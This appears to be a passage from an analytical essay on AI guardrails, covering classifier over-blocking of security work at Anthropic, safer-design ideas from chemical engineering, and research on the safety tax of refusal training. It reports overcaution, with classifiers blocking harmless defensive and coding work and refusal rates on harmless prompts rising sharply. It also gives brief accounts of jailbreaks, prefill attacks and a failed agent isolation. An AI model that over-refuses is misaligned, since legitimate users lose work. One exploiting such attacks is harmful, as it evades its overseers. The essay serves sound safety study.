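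A small share of defenders can change the result. Suppose that for 1 in 100 harmless users, a block does 1,000 times the usual damage. The average damage from a block is then about 11 times what it was, and the threshold rises from 0.01% to 0.11%. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French programming site Developpez.com, reports that security researchers complained in June that Fable blocked even simple code analysis, apparently in response to keywords. If many requests of that kind come from people defending real systems, a threshold based on the ordinary user's inconvenience is too low.

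Strict guardrails also hinder programmers who have no interest in security. paddo points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. In a footnote, Anthropic attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, which triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

The usual reply is to treat defenders separately through trusted access, so the developer can keep a low threshold for blocking everybody else's requests. Another way is to limit what the model can be used for. Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the verification programme for security professionals. The product scans their code for flaws, checks for new ones as the code changes, and tracks repairs. Customers get most of the defensive benefit without direct access to an unrestricted model.

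Neither remedy helps a small team much unless the team arranged it before an attack. A better classifier may never fully remove that team's loss, because a victim and an attacker can ask for help with an exploit in exactly the same words.

### Blocking what weaker models already do

The events of June are awkward for Anthropic's position. Its own tests showed that less capable models could find the same flaws, so Fable's answers added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. In one case, Fable had also written code to demonstrate how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. With H close to zero, under the rule, the developer should answer. Anthropic nevertheless trained a classifier to block the technique, which hindered ordinary programmers.

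Anthropic could reply that a safety margin always includes harmless requests, and that a developer can't test every request against a dozen weaker models before deciding whether to block it. That explains why Fable blocked such requests at launch, but not why Anthropic should strengthen the block after finding that the behaviour involved only "routine defensive cybersecurity work". A method that gets harmless requests past the block may, with more effort, get harmful ones past it too. But Anthropic itself thought the reported jailbreak was minor and exposed none of the model's unusual abilities.

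The export controls are probably the better explanation. Anthropic developed the new classifier while working closely with the government, when both models were offline for most or all of their users. For Anthropic and its customers, getting Fable back was well worth the extra false positives in coding, but the benefit came mainly from ending the shutdown, and the classifier itself may have prevented very little harm.

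Anthropic has since proposed a way to avoid this. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn into a real attack
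- how easily someone could find out about it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. If the government had accepted such a scale in June, it would have had grounds for a milder response than an order that cut off everyone's access to two models.

### The developer judges its own trade-off

Anthropic judges how much harm to fear and how much inconvenience is acceptable, and then reports whether its own classifiers are working. It has commercial reasons both to loosen its restrictions and to keep them. Strict guardrails annoy paying customers, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the changes in that release partly as an answer to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. A company under that pressure may loosen too early. But the restrictions on distillation and AI development also hinder competitors,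 and the system card's table of contents lists the restrictions on AI development as "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic may be sincere about the danger, but outsiders can't easily separate that concern from its commercial motives.

Outside testing is a partial answer. CAISI examined Fable's cybersecurity safeguards before and after the July change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has also promised to let government partners test its guardrails before it releases models that advance dangerous abilities. But these tests mostly check whether harmful requests get through, so a classifier could do very well on them while blocking many harmless requests.

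The figures for over-blocking come mainly from Anthropic, and most of them are relative. "55% fewer blocks" could leave one session in 50 with a block or one in 500, depending on Fable 5.1's starting rate. The three reductions since August also cover different products and count different things, so multiplying them wouldn't give a reliable total. To check whether the classifier is becoming more precise, as promised, outsiders would need to run every version on the same two sets of requests, one harmless and one harmful, and publish the share of each set that it gets wrong. If more harmless requests got through, that would show greater precision only if harmful ones didn't get through more often too. Otherwise, at least part of the change would come from less strict blocking.

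## The case for building safety in from the start

Supporters of building safety in ask whether a model needs a dangerous ability at all, while people who argue over how strict guardrails should be mostly take the ability as given and disagree about who may use it. If a bank's customer-service model never learned virology, nobody has to design a classifier to block virology answers, and no customer has a harmless question blocked by that classifier's mistakes. Much of this argument comes from older branches of engineering, especially chemical plant design.

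### Kletz and the chemical plants

In June 1974, an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The plant converted only a little of its raw material on each pass and recirculated the rest, so it held a large stock of hot, flammable liquid under pressure. Engineers usually handled such hazards by adding protective equipment. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, who wrote in *Inherently Safer Plants* that "what you don't have, can't leak", thought they should first try to hold less of the liquid.

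This is inherently safer design. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, names four strategies. An example of each:

- Minimisation: replace a big reaction vessel with a long thin tube, which leaks slowly and which an operator can shut off with a valve.
- Substitution: purify helium with silica gel, which can't burn, instead of carbon, which can explode once it has soaked up enough oxygen.
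- Moderation: absorb nitroglycerine in an inert material, as Alfred Nobel did to make dynamite.
- Simplification: move two valves close together, so that workers on different floors can't misunderstand each other.

Kletz distinguishes inherent safety from protection that works by itself. A water spray puts out a fire only if somebody or something turns it on and the valves open. Fire insulation needs no switch, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Using a material that can't burn is inherently safer because it needs neither the spray nor the insulation.

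In 1984, a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of methyl isocyanate, a very toxic chemical. *Application of Inherently Safe Principles to Projects* (Hoff, 2023) gives estimates of 4,000 to 20,000 deaths. The factory had several safety devices, but they failed. The factory made the chemical and then used it up in making pesticide, and stored it in between only because that was convenient. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, without that storage the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank. Within a year, the disaster had led many companies to reduce or eliminate such stocks.

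Several safeguards together can look safer than they are. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and for unrelated reasons, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if a single cause such as neglected maintenance disables all of them, the true figure may be close to one in ten. Similarly, one cleverly disguised request might get past both an AI model's refusals and the classifier around it.

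Inherent safety can reduce efficiency, as Kletz acknowledges. Silica gel, for example, purifies helium less efficiently than carbon does. Companies may also pass up safer designs that save money. Higee, a compact rotating device for distillation, could halve the cost of the equipment while holding much less liquid, but very few companies installed one. Managers distrusted the rotating parts, and the saving was too small a share of a whole project's cost to risk a delay. An AI company about to start a months-long pretraining run has a similar reason to avoid an untried training method, even one expected to make the model safer without making it less capable.

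### An order of precedence

The US Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, turns Kletz's preference into a procedure. It ranks protective measures from most to least effective, and engineers should move down the list only when the better measures aren't feasible or sufficient. The Department wrote it for military equipment, so applying it to AI in the examples below takes some judgement.

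| Step | In a chemical plant | In an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a design without the hazard | Use the toxic chemical as it is made and store none | Give an email assistant no power to send money |
| 2. Change the design to make a mishap rarer or milder | Use a smaller tank | Filter most virology out of the training data |
| 3. Add engineered features or devices | Relief valves, gas scrubbers | Refusals, classifiers, fallbacks |
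| 4. Add warning devices | Gas alarms | Alerts about suspicious accounts |
| 5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective gear | Notices, drills, masks | Usage policies, advice to users |

Data filtering would belong on step 1 if it were perfect, but filters miss things, and a model can work out some of the removed facts from others. Refusals are harder to place because developers train them into the model, but they work more like a guard bolted onto a machine than a change of design. The ability is still there, and a jailbreak or some retraining can bring it back out. Usage policies are on the bottom step because a rule against weapons work restrains only the people who choose to follow it.

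The Department never lets an organisation record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of bottom-step measures such as training and warnings. Where a mishap could kill or permanently disable someone, the organisation should avoid relying on these measures alone. An AI developer whose only safeguard against mass casualties was its terms of service would fall well short of this standard. The upper steps matter even more for open-weight models, because anyone who runs a copy can discard everything from step 3 down.

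Deliberate misuse complicates the comparison between chemicals and AI models. The Department defines a mishap as unintentional, but much of the danger from AI comes from people who cause harm on purpose. People writing jailbreaks look for the weakest safeguard, which is one more reason to prefer removing a hazard to guarding it.

The other difference favours the guards, because the hazard in an AI model is sometimes part of the product. Bhopal could do without its tank, and no customer wanted the chemical in it, but a vaccine laboratory wants virology and a programmer wants a model that can find security flaws. So it's worth asking whether users need each ability or whether it was left in only for convenience. Nobody would notice if a bank's chatbot lost its knowledge of virology, but a general-purpose model sold to banks, hospitals and laboratories can't lose much without disappointing some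 customers, unless the developer trains more than one version and pays for the extra pretraining.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would object to looking for safety inside the model. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators and managers, and that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When the lander unfolded its legs, the sensors probably produced a brief signal that looked like a touchdown. The software then switched off the engines, as specified, while the craft was still well above the ground. More reliable sensors or software would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in how they fitted together.

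Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. Each level of an organisation sets limits for the level below it and needs feedback on whether those limits are holding. For an AI agent, the levels might be the law, the developer, the company that uses the agent, the employee who gives it a task, and the software that grants or refuses it access to files. A good model can't make up for a missing limit at another level.

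The break-in at Hugging Face fits this account well. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test, so it depended on keeping the agents isolated, and the isolation failed. If Leveson is right, developers who want safety from the start have to plan permissions, records and a way to stop an agent along with the training data.

### Safety as an aim of training

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue for making the training data itself safer. Once a model has learned harmful material, they argue, later training can teach it when to withhold that material but can't reliably remove it. They used another model to rewrite harmful web pages with context and explanation, because simply deleting such material would leave a model without important knowledge, such as the history of the Holocaust. In Kletz's terms this is moderation, using the same substance in a less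 dangerous form. Only experiments can show how well models trained on such data withstand attacks.

Another proposal is to make safety an explicit constraint or a core objective whenever a model is trained further, instead of subordinating it to capability. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, which compared 32 open-weight models and found that further training can make a model less safe. For instance, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several existing models on the output of its own reasoning model, R1, and the resulting models were consistently less safe than the originals.

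A little notation shows why this could matter. Let w stand for the model's weights, A(w) for its score on useful tasks and R(w) for how often it gives harmful answers. A developer who repairs safety late first looks for the w with the highest A(w), and then adjusts w to bring R(w) down. If another round of training for ability follows, R(w) may creep back up, because nothing in the objective counts against it. A developer who treats safety as a constraint looks instead for

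the highest A(w) among all w with R(w) ≤ r,

where r is the highest rate of harmful answers it will accept. It keeps that condition in every round, so an improvement in ability that pushes R(w) above r doesn't qualify.

The condition may lower the best achievable A(w), or it may leave it unchanged if some equally able set of weights also meets the condition. But R(w) is always an estimate from tests, so a model can meet the condition and still be harmful in ways that nobody tested for.

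### Designs that avoid the danger

Some researchers want developers to build a different kind of system. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain the world without acting in it or having goals of its own. One part would propose theories that fit the data and give each a probability. A second would use those theories to answer questions, and would report uncertainty where the theories conflict. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

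If it works, Scientist AI would remove the risk of an AI system pursuing aims its makers didn't intend. It would do much less to prevent misuse, because a system built to answer truthfully would also help a would-be poisoner unless somebody added a guardrail. Users could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which step would best achieve some goal and then carrying out the answer. Customers want agents, and the leading companies now sell them.

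Bengio and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that Scientist AI could watch over an ordinary agent. It would estimate the probability that each proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high. This use puts it back down at step 3, as a guard. It might be a better guard than current classifiers, because any rule for weighing harm against inconvenience needs an honest estimate of the probability of harm.

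Guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues described in 2024, would require a proof that the system is safe. The approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification, so far as the world model is accurate.

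For a system that controls an electricity grid, the world model would contain the equations for how power flows, and the specification might state that no line may carry more than its limit. The verifier would then have to show that the system's commands keep every line within its limit under every pattern of demand the world model allows. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that pursues this approach.

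A grid is a favourable case because engineers know the physics and can define failure. For a chatbot, the world model would have to cover what millions of people might do with an answer. AI systems have become very good at finding proofs, so the proof may be easier than the world model. Nobody has a model of human behaviour accurate enough for such a proof to be worth much. Both designs could suit particular uses long before either could replace a general-purpose assistant.

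### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft is trying something less radical by writing down its priorities before it trains the models they apply to. In September 2026 it opened a public consultation on Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The 37-page draft should guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

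Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Suppose an agent preparing a report lacks permission to open a file. Under the code, it should stop and say so, even if it could easily find a password in somebody's old emails. Microsoft would knowingly accept some unfinished reports to keep humans in control.

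Writing down the ranking of aims early tells the people who design the tests and rate the answers which aim should win when two conflict in training, so they don't have to settle it in the last week before a release. Still, Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training when it published the document. Turning a ranking into behaviour takes examples and tests, and the resulting model will still have the abilities it is supposed to use with restraint. The code also deals mainly with whether people can control the model, rather than whether the wrong people can use it.

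Suleyman had earlier set out Microsoft's plan for "humanist superintelligence", which would include stronger safety controls from the outset, according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. But the company doesn't think early rules are enough, and in a 2026 report covered by IT Brief UK, it called for oversight throughout a product's life instead of a single review before release.

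### What nobody can know at the start

A serious objection is that developers can't do most of this work early. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made the classic version of this argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, habits and whole industries depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

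AI developers have had similar surprises. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, which OpenAI published in 2022, reports that the company worried about political disinformation when it first offered GPT-3. The misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. A company that had spent its whole safety budget at the start would have spent much of it on the wrong problem. The developer of a general-purpose model is in an even worse position than the royal commission, because it doesn't know what the model will be able to do until after training.

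Developers who think this way favour staged release, in which they let a small group use the model and fix what goes wrong before letting in more people. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November while it looked for signs of misuse. Over-blocking is especially hard to find any other way. Anthropic, for instance, could hardly have predicted which harmless questions patients and doctors would ask Fable 5.

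Early measures can also be the hardest to reverse. A developer can replace an overcautious classifier in weeks, but to restore a subject filtered out of the training data, it has to pay to train the model again. Collingridge's dilemma therefore applies to safety measures as much as to the technology they are meant to control. The best reason for waiting is probably that a developer who acts early on a bad guess may find the mistake hard to undo.

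However, learning from use works only if the first mistakes are small enough to survive. Staged release works for errors that the developer can notice and reverse, such as spam, but releasing a model to 1% of users doesn't reduce the harm to 1% if a single user can start an epidemic.

Some harm also happens before a model is released. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that a company may discover in testing that its new model is dangerous and keep it private. Somebody could still steal the model or let it out by accident, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. The break-in at Hugging Face also began in a test, so no schedule for releasing models to customers would have prevented it.

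CFG wants governments to decide in advance which systems are too dangerous to develop, and to demand safety guarantees before work on risky ones begins. It argues that tests before release are not enough because dangerous behaviour may appear only in use, and mentions that people got round ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its launch. But this evidence can also be used against CFG's proposal, since people planning before a model exists would probably miss the same problems that testers miss in the finished model.

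The planners don't need to foresee everything, though. They can see that published weights can't be recalled, or that an agent with a company's bank password can empty its account, without forecasting a model's exact abilities. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later, and developers can often recognise the ones that aren't. Safety engineers don't expect an early analysis to be complete either. The Department of Defense standard requires officials to review and accept the revised risk if experience after a system enters service reveals new hazards.

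### Do late fixes cost more?

Engineers often argue more simply that safety work should start early because mistakes cost far more to fix later. The usual figures come from Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which drew on large projects at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. By these figures, correcting a mistake in the requirements costs about 5 times as much during design as it does while the team is still writing them, about 10 times as much during coding and about 50 times as much during testing. A plausible explanation is that one wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, along with the tests and manuals that go with them.

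Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the sources of such figures and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. One report on NASA projects listed nine sources for the effect. Only Boehm's contained real project data, four were fictitious examples, and the largest figure, a thousandfold increase, had no source. Some other studies had data, and a few supported a steep rise, but Menzies and colleagues could rarely obtain the original numbers to check them.

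They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time by the minute and recorded when each mistake entered the project and when somebody removed it. To get the time per fix, the researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of mistakes the team fixed in it. For mistakes in the requirements, the results compare with Boehm's figures like this:

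| When the team fixed the mistake | Boehm's relative cost | Median minutes in the 171 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 1 | 13 |
| Design inspection | 5 | 9 |
| Code inspection | 10 | 13 |
| System test | 50 | 24 |

The time roughly doubles between the first row and the last, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The study's only significant increase was for planning mistakes, which took three times as long to fix in unit testing as in an early review.

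This is good evidence that the effect isn't universal, which is all that Menzies and colleagues claim. The projects were mostly small, with a median of six people working for two months. All of them used a method that encourages developers to find mistakes early, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that promotes it. The data stop at delivery, so they don't cover repairs to a product that customers already use. Menzies and colleagues answer that the older studies found steep increases well before delivery, which should have shown up here. They accept that the effect may persist in very large systems or in basic architecture, and say that an aircraft carrier's design, for example, may be too expensive to change later.

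Some parts of an AI product are easier to change late than others. Developers revise the classifier and the software around the model all the time, but changing the pretraining data can mean training the model again from the start. Pretraining usually takes far more computing than fine-tuning, so a late fix is much more demanding when fine-tuning isn't enough.

The decision can be put as a simple comparison. Suppose preventing a hazard early costs 1, including whatever legitimate users lose by it. Let q be the probability that the hazard turns out to be real, r the cost of fixing it later, and d the damage it does before the fix. Waiting then costs q × (r + d) on average, so acting early is better when

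q > 1 / (r + d).

If Boehm's figure holds and r is 50, and the hazard does no damage before it is fixed, a developer should act early on any hazard with more than a 2% chance of being real. If r is only 2, as in the 171 projects, the chance has to exceed 50%, so waiting usually makes sense. But if the hazard would do damage of 998 before anyone fixed it, the threshold is 0.1% when r is 2 and only slightly lower when r is 50.

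So the dispute over repair costs matters most for hazards that do little harm while they last, such as a classifier that mishandles the word "protein". For a model that might help somebody cause an epidemic, the decision depends almost entirely on d.

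## Does safety training make models less capable?

Developers usually do safety training near the end of a model's training, and many people suspect that it undoes some of the earlier work. Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as the drop in a model's average score on harmless tasks after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't drop. The main model in *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) averaged 63.40% on three reasoning tests before safety training. It averaged 32.49% after training on one set of refusals, a tax of 30.91 points, and 56.31% after training on a different set, a tax of 7.09 points. Both sets had 1,000 examples, so the size of the tax depends heavily on how a developer teaches refusal.

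The measured loss of capability, or "tax", also depends on the starting point. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the pretrained model as the baseline, so the difference can include the effects of whatever else the model learned in post-training. The paper also records a negative tax when a model improves, rather than counting it as zero.

### Earlier findings

The suspicion that safety training makes models less capable predates chatbots. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to image classifiers, which lost accuracy when researchers trained them to withstand deliberate attacks.

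In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple measures, such as a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, didn't make large language models perform worse. The next year, another Anthropic team trained models on human ratings. The small models got worse at many standard tests, but the larger ones got better at some, an improvement the team called an "alignment bonus".

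In 2022, OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered much, but not all, of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the later training.

Lin and colleagues then compared several remedies and got the best results from model merging, which blends the weights from before and after the training. If w₀ and w₁ are the two sets of weights, the merged model uses

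w = (1 − a) × w₀ + a × w₁,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. A small a preserves more of the old abilities and less of the new behaviour. According to Wang and colleagues, a slight loss remained even so.

These early studies are only indirect evidence about guardrails, because most of them tested the effects of training models to be generally helpful and well behaved. Refusing dangerous requests was just one part of that training.

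### Ten minutes of safety training

Huang and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. They simplified DeepSeek's process for making R1 into two stages. In the first, a developer trains an ordinary model on worked solutions to hard problems. In the second, the developer trains that model to refuse harmful requests.

The team downloaded three models that had already been through the first stage, all descended from Alibaba's 32-billion-weight Qwen-32B-instruct. For the second stage, the team used two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of thinking and a flat refusal. SafeChain has long thinking that leads to a safe answer. To measure safety, the team asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions and had a separate AI system judge the answers.

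These are the results for the main model, s1.1-32B, in per cent:

| Version | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH500 (mathematics) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
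| Then SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse on all three tests than before it learned to reason. The model went from solving 12 of the 30 mathematics competition problems to solving 4. The training took about ten minutes on eight high-end chips.

The experiment doesn't isolate what went wrong. One plausible explanation is that the model saw the same short piece of reasoning a thousand times and learned to reason briefly about everything, because the training included no examples of working through ordinary problems to counter this. If so, much of the loss came from a habit of reasoning too briefly rather than from missing knowledge.

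The other two models lost about 15 points each on the science test after DirectRefusal. After SafeChain, DeepSeek's own 32-billion-weight model lost 1 point, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable, at least when a developer trains for one after the other.

Their third model, LIMO-32B, doesn't fit that description well. After SafeChain training, its science test score fell 8 points and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so it lost capability without the safety gain a trade-off should bring. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could even improve reasoning on some tests, so the two papers also disagree about the dataset's effects.

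In tests like this, "harmful" covers a wide range of requests. One example in the paper asks for the f-word in Spanish. The reasoning model found it after about 700 words of reasoning. After SafeChain training, it still tried to answer but got the word wrong.

### Refusals in the model's own words

SafeChain's examples came from a model closely related to the DeepSeek model it was used to train. Huang and colleagues guessed that SafeChain did so little damage because the text was probably similar to the model's own output. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) based a remedy on this guess in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*.

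Before training, they ask the model to rewrite the reasoning and answer in each safety example in its own words. If the model exceeds a length limit or comments on the task instead of doing it, they use the original text. They then train the model on the resulting examples in the usual way.

The team tested this on a 7-billion-weight model, s1.1-7B, which averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before any safety training. It scored 38.3% on three safety tests, where higher is safer. With three different safety datasets, the averages afterwards were:

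| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

The improvements of 30.2% on DirectRefusal and 21.2% on R1-ACT in the paper's abstract are percentage points. Rewriting made the DirectRefusal score about 2.6 times as high. The tax on that dataset fell from 39.3 points to 9.1, which is still substantial. On STAR-1 it fell only from 17.1 points to 13.7.

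Training of this kind adjusts the weights to make the example text more probable. If the text is nothing like what the model would write, the weights have to move a long way, which disturbs other abilities. Text the model wrote itself is already fairly probable, so it requires a smaller adjustment. In support of this, Xie and colleagues found that adding more of the original data moved the model further from its starting point and made its reasoning worse, while raising the share of rewritten examples did the opposite.

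They also found that ten examples were enough to train the model to refuse effectively. The model could apparently already distinguish harmful requests and only had to learn to refuse them. This suggests that large losses in capability are more likely to result from training a model much harder than necessary than to be an unavoidable effect of making it safe.

### Keeping safety from undoing reasoning

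Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. They call their method SAVeR² and its scores "verifiable rewards". For mathematics, that means checking the final answer, and for programming it means running the program. The safety scores are softer, because another AI model judges them against written guidelines. It looks for four things:

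- thinking that considers whether the request is harmful
- no harmful material in the thinking or the answer
- an answer that agrees with the thinking
- useful advice along with any refusal.

A model can do well on one overall safety score without reasoning safely, but separate scores should make that harder. Sun and colleagues also mix ordinary reasoning problems into the training so that the model keeps practising them.

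The other main ingredient is a piece of geometry. At each step of training, let gₛ be the change in the weights that would most improve safety, and gᵣ the change that would most improve reasoning. Each is a long list of numbers, one for every weight. Their inner product, written gₛ · gᵣ, comes from multiplying the lists together entry by entry and adding up the results. If it is negative, the safety change would make reasoning worse. In that case, SAVeR² replaces gₛ with

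gₛ − [(gₛ · gᵣ) / (gᵣ · gᵣ)] × gᵣ,

which removes the part that works against reasoning and leaves the rest alone.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with gᵣ = (1, 0) for reasoning and gₛ = (−1, 2) for safety. Raising the first weight improves reasoning, but the safety change would lower it. The inner product of gᵣ and gₛ is −1 and gᵣ · gᵣ is 1, so the corrected safety change is (−1, 2) + (1, 0) = (0, 2). This still raises the second weight, which helps safety, but leaves the first unchanged.

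This works exactly only for infinitely small steps. Real steps are larger, and the small errors can accumulate, so the mathematics limits the tax without guaranteeing that it is zero. Sun and colleagues describe their method as effectively eliminating the tax, and the measured averages come close to that:

| Model size (weights) | Ability before | Ability after | Tax in points |
|---|---|---|---|
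| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 47.39 | 0 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 64.82 | 0.68 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 73.84 | 0 |
| 671 billion | 86.63 | 85.29 | 1.34 |

The first three rows show averages over five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, and the last row shows the score on a single knowledge test, MMLU. Safety scores rose a great deal at the same time, from an average of 44% to 93% for the 7-billion-weight model.

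However, the averages hide some losses. The 7-billion-weight model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.76% to 33.73%, but small gains elsewhere kept its average almost level. Safety training also raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts that looked harmful from under 5% to nearly 48%. Extra training on harmless examples lowered that rate to 22%. A developer could therefore report almost no safety tax for this model even though it refused many more harmless prompts.

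When the team left out the geometric correction, the model's score on MATH500 fell by about 2.5 points and its programming score by about 1. Leaving out the ordinary reasoning problems instead lowered the two scores by about 2.5 and 3.6 points, respectively. Including those problems, which OpenAI had done in another form for InstructGPT, was therefore at least as important as the geometric correction.

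Both sets of experiments used the STAR-1 dataset. Training on it lowered the score of Xie's 7-billion-weight model by 17 points, but Sun's by only 4. The models, tests and training settings differed, so neither number is a general measure of how much STAR-1 reduces capability.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) proposes a different remedy, which is to train reasoning models to decide whether a request is safe before they start thinking. The method is based on the observation that these models were much safer with their thinking switched off. The paper reports that the trained models were safer and reasoned about as well as before.

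This weakens the argument for relaxing guardrails to preserve capability. If most of the capability loss comes from crude training, developers can reduce it with better methods while keeping the refusals. Anyone who argues for fewer refusals on these grounds would have to show that a loss remains even with those methods.

### When later training erodes safety

Training for ability can also make a model less safe. In Huang's main experiment, the stage that taught the model to reason through problems raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. A developer who tested safety only before that stage would have missed the increase.

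Training a model on reasoning examples can misalign it even when the examples contain no harmful content. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies this problem with 10,000 such examples. A keyword search flagged 1.5% of them, nearly all because they mentioned the poison ricin in chemistry or science problems.

Distillation can have the same effect, and the damage is sometimes large. Li and colleagues examined a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They added text to harmful requests to nudge the model to start working on them. In one set of tests, this attack succeeded 7.9% of the time before distillation and 58.6% afterwards.

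Training a model to reason may make it less safe because the new training overwrites its old refusals, or because thinking itself can lead it towards complying. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the second idea with Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Users can switch these models' thinking on or off without changing the weights, so overwritten refusals can't explain a difference between the two settings. With thinking on, the share of unsafe final answers rose at all four model sizes tested. It rose from 31.7% to 40.8% for the model with 1.7 billion weights, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% for the largest, with 8 billion, which could have been chance.

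Latif and colleagues also compared two branches of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish each stage of its training. The branch trained to reason gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of the harmful requests in one test, compared with 3.9% for the ordinary branch. But the branches were trained on different data and for different purposes, so they don't attribute the gap to reasoning alone.

More reasoning doesn't always make a model less safe. The three safest of the 32 open models in Li's comparison were all reasoning models. One of them was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. An attack that wrote the start of the model's answer for it worked up to 35.2% of the time with fast thinking, but never with slow thinking on the same test. Apparently, a model that has learned to reconsider can use the extra time to detect a problem.

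Developers can repair some of the damage afterwards. Latif's team took VibeThinker-3B, a small model tuned for reasoning, and trained it on just 30 prompts, half of them harmful. They tested many slightly altered copies of the model, moved its weights towards those of the better copies, and kept pulling them back towards their starting values. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while the number of mathematics problems solved fell from 186 to 185 out of 200. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single training run, and the same AI model graded responses in both the training and the main safety test.

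Developers also seem able to change a model's other behaviour while protecting its refusals. *Thomson* (2026) describes a "realignment" procedure that kept general ability within a point of its starting level and reduced refusals of unsafe requests by only 0.8 points. The methods it was compared with reduced refusals more, yet changed the intended behaviour less.

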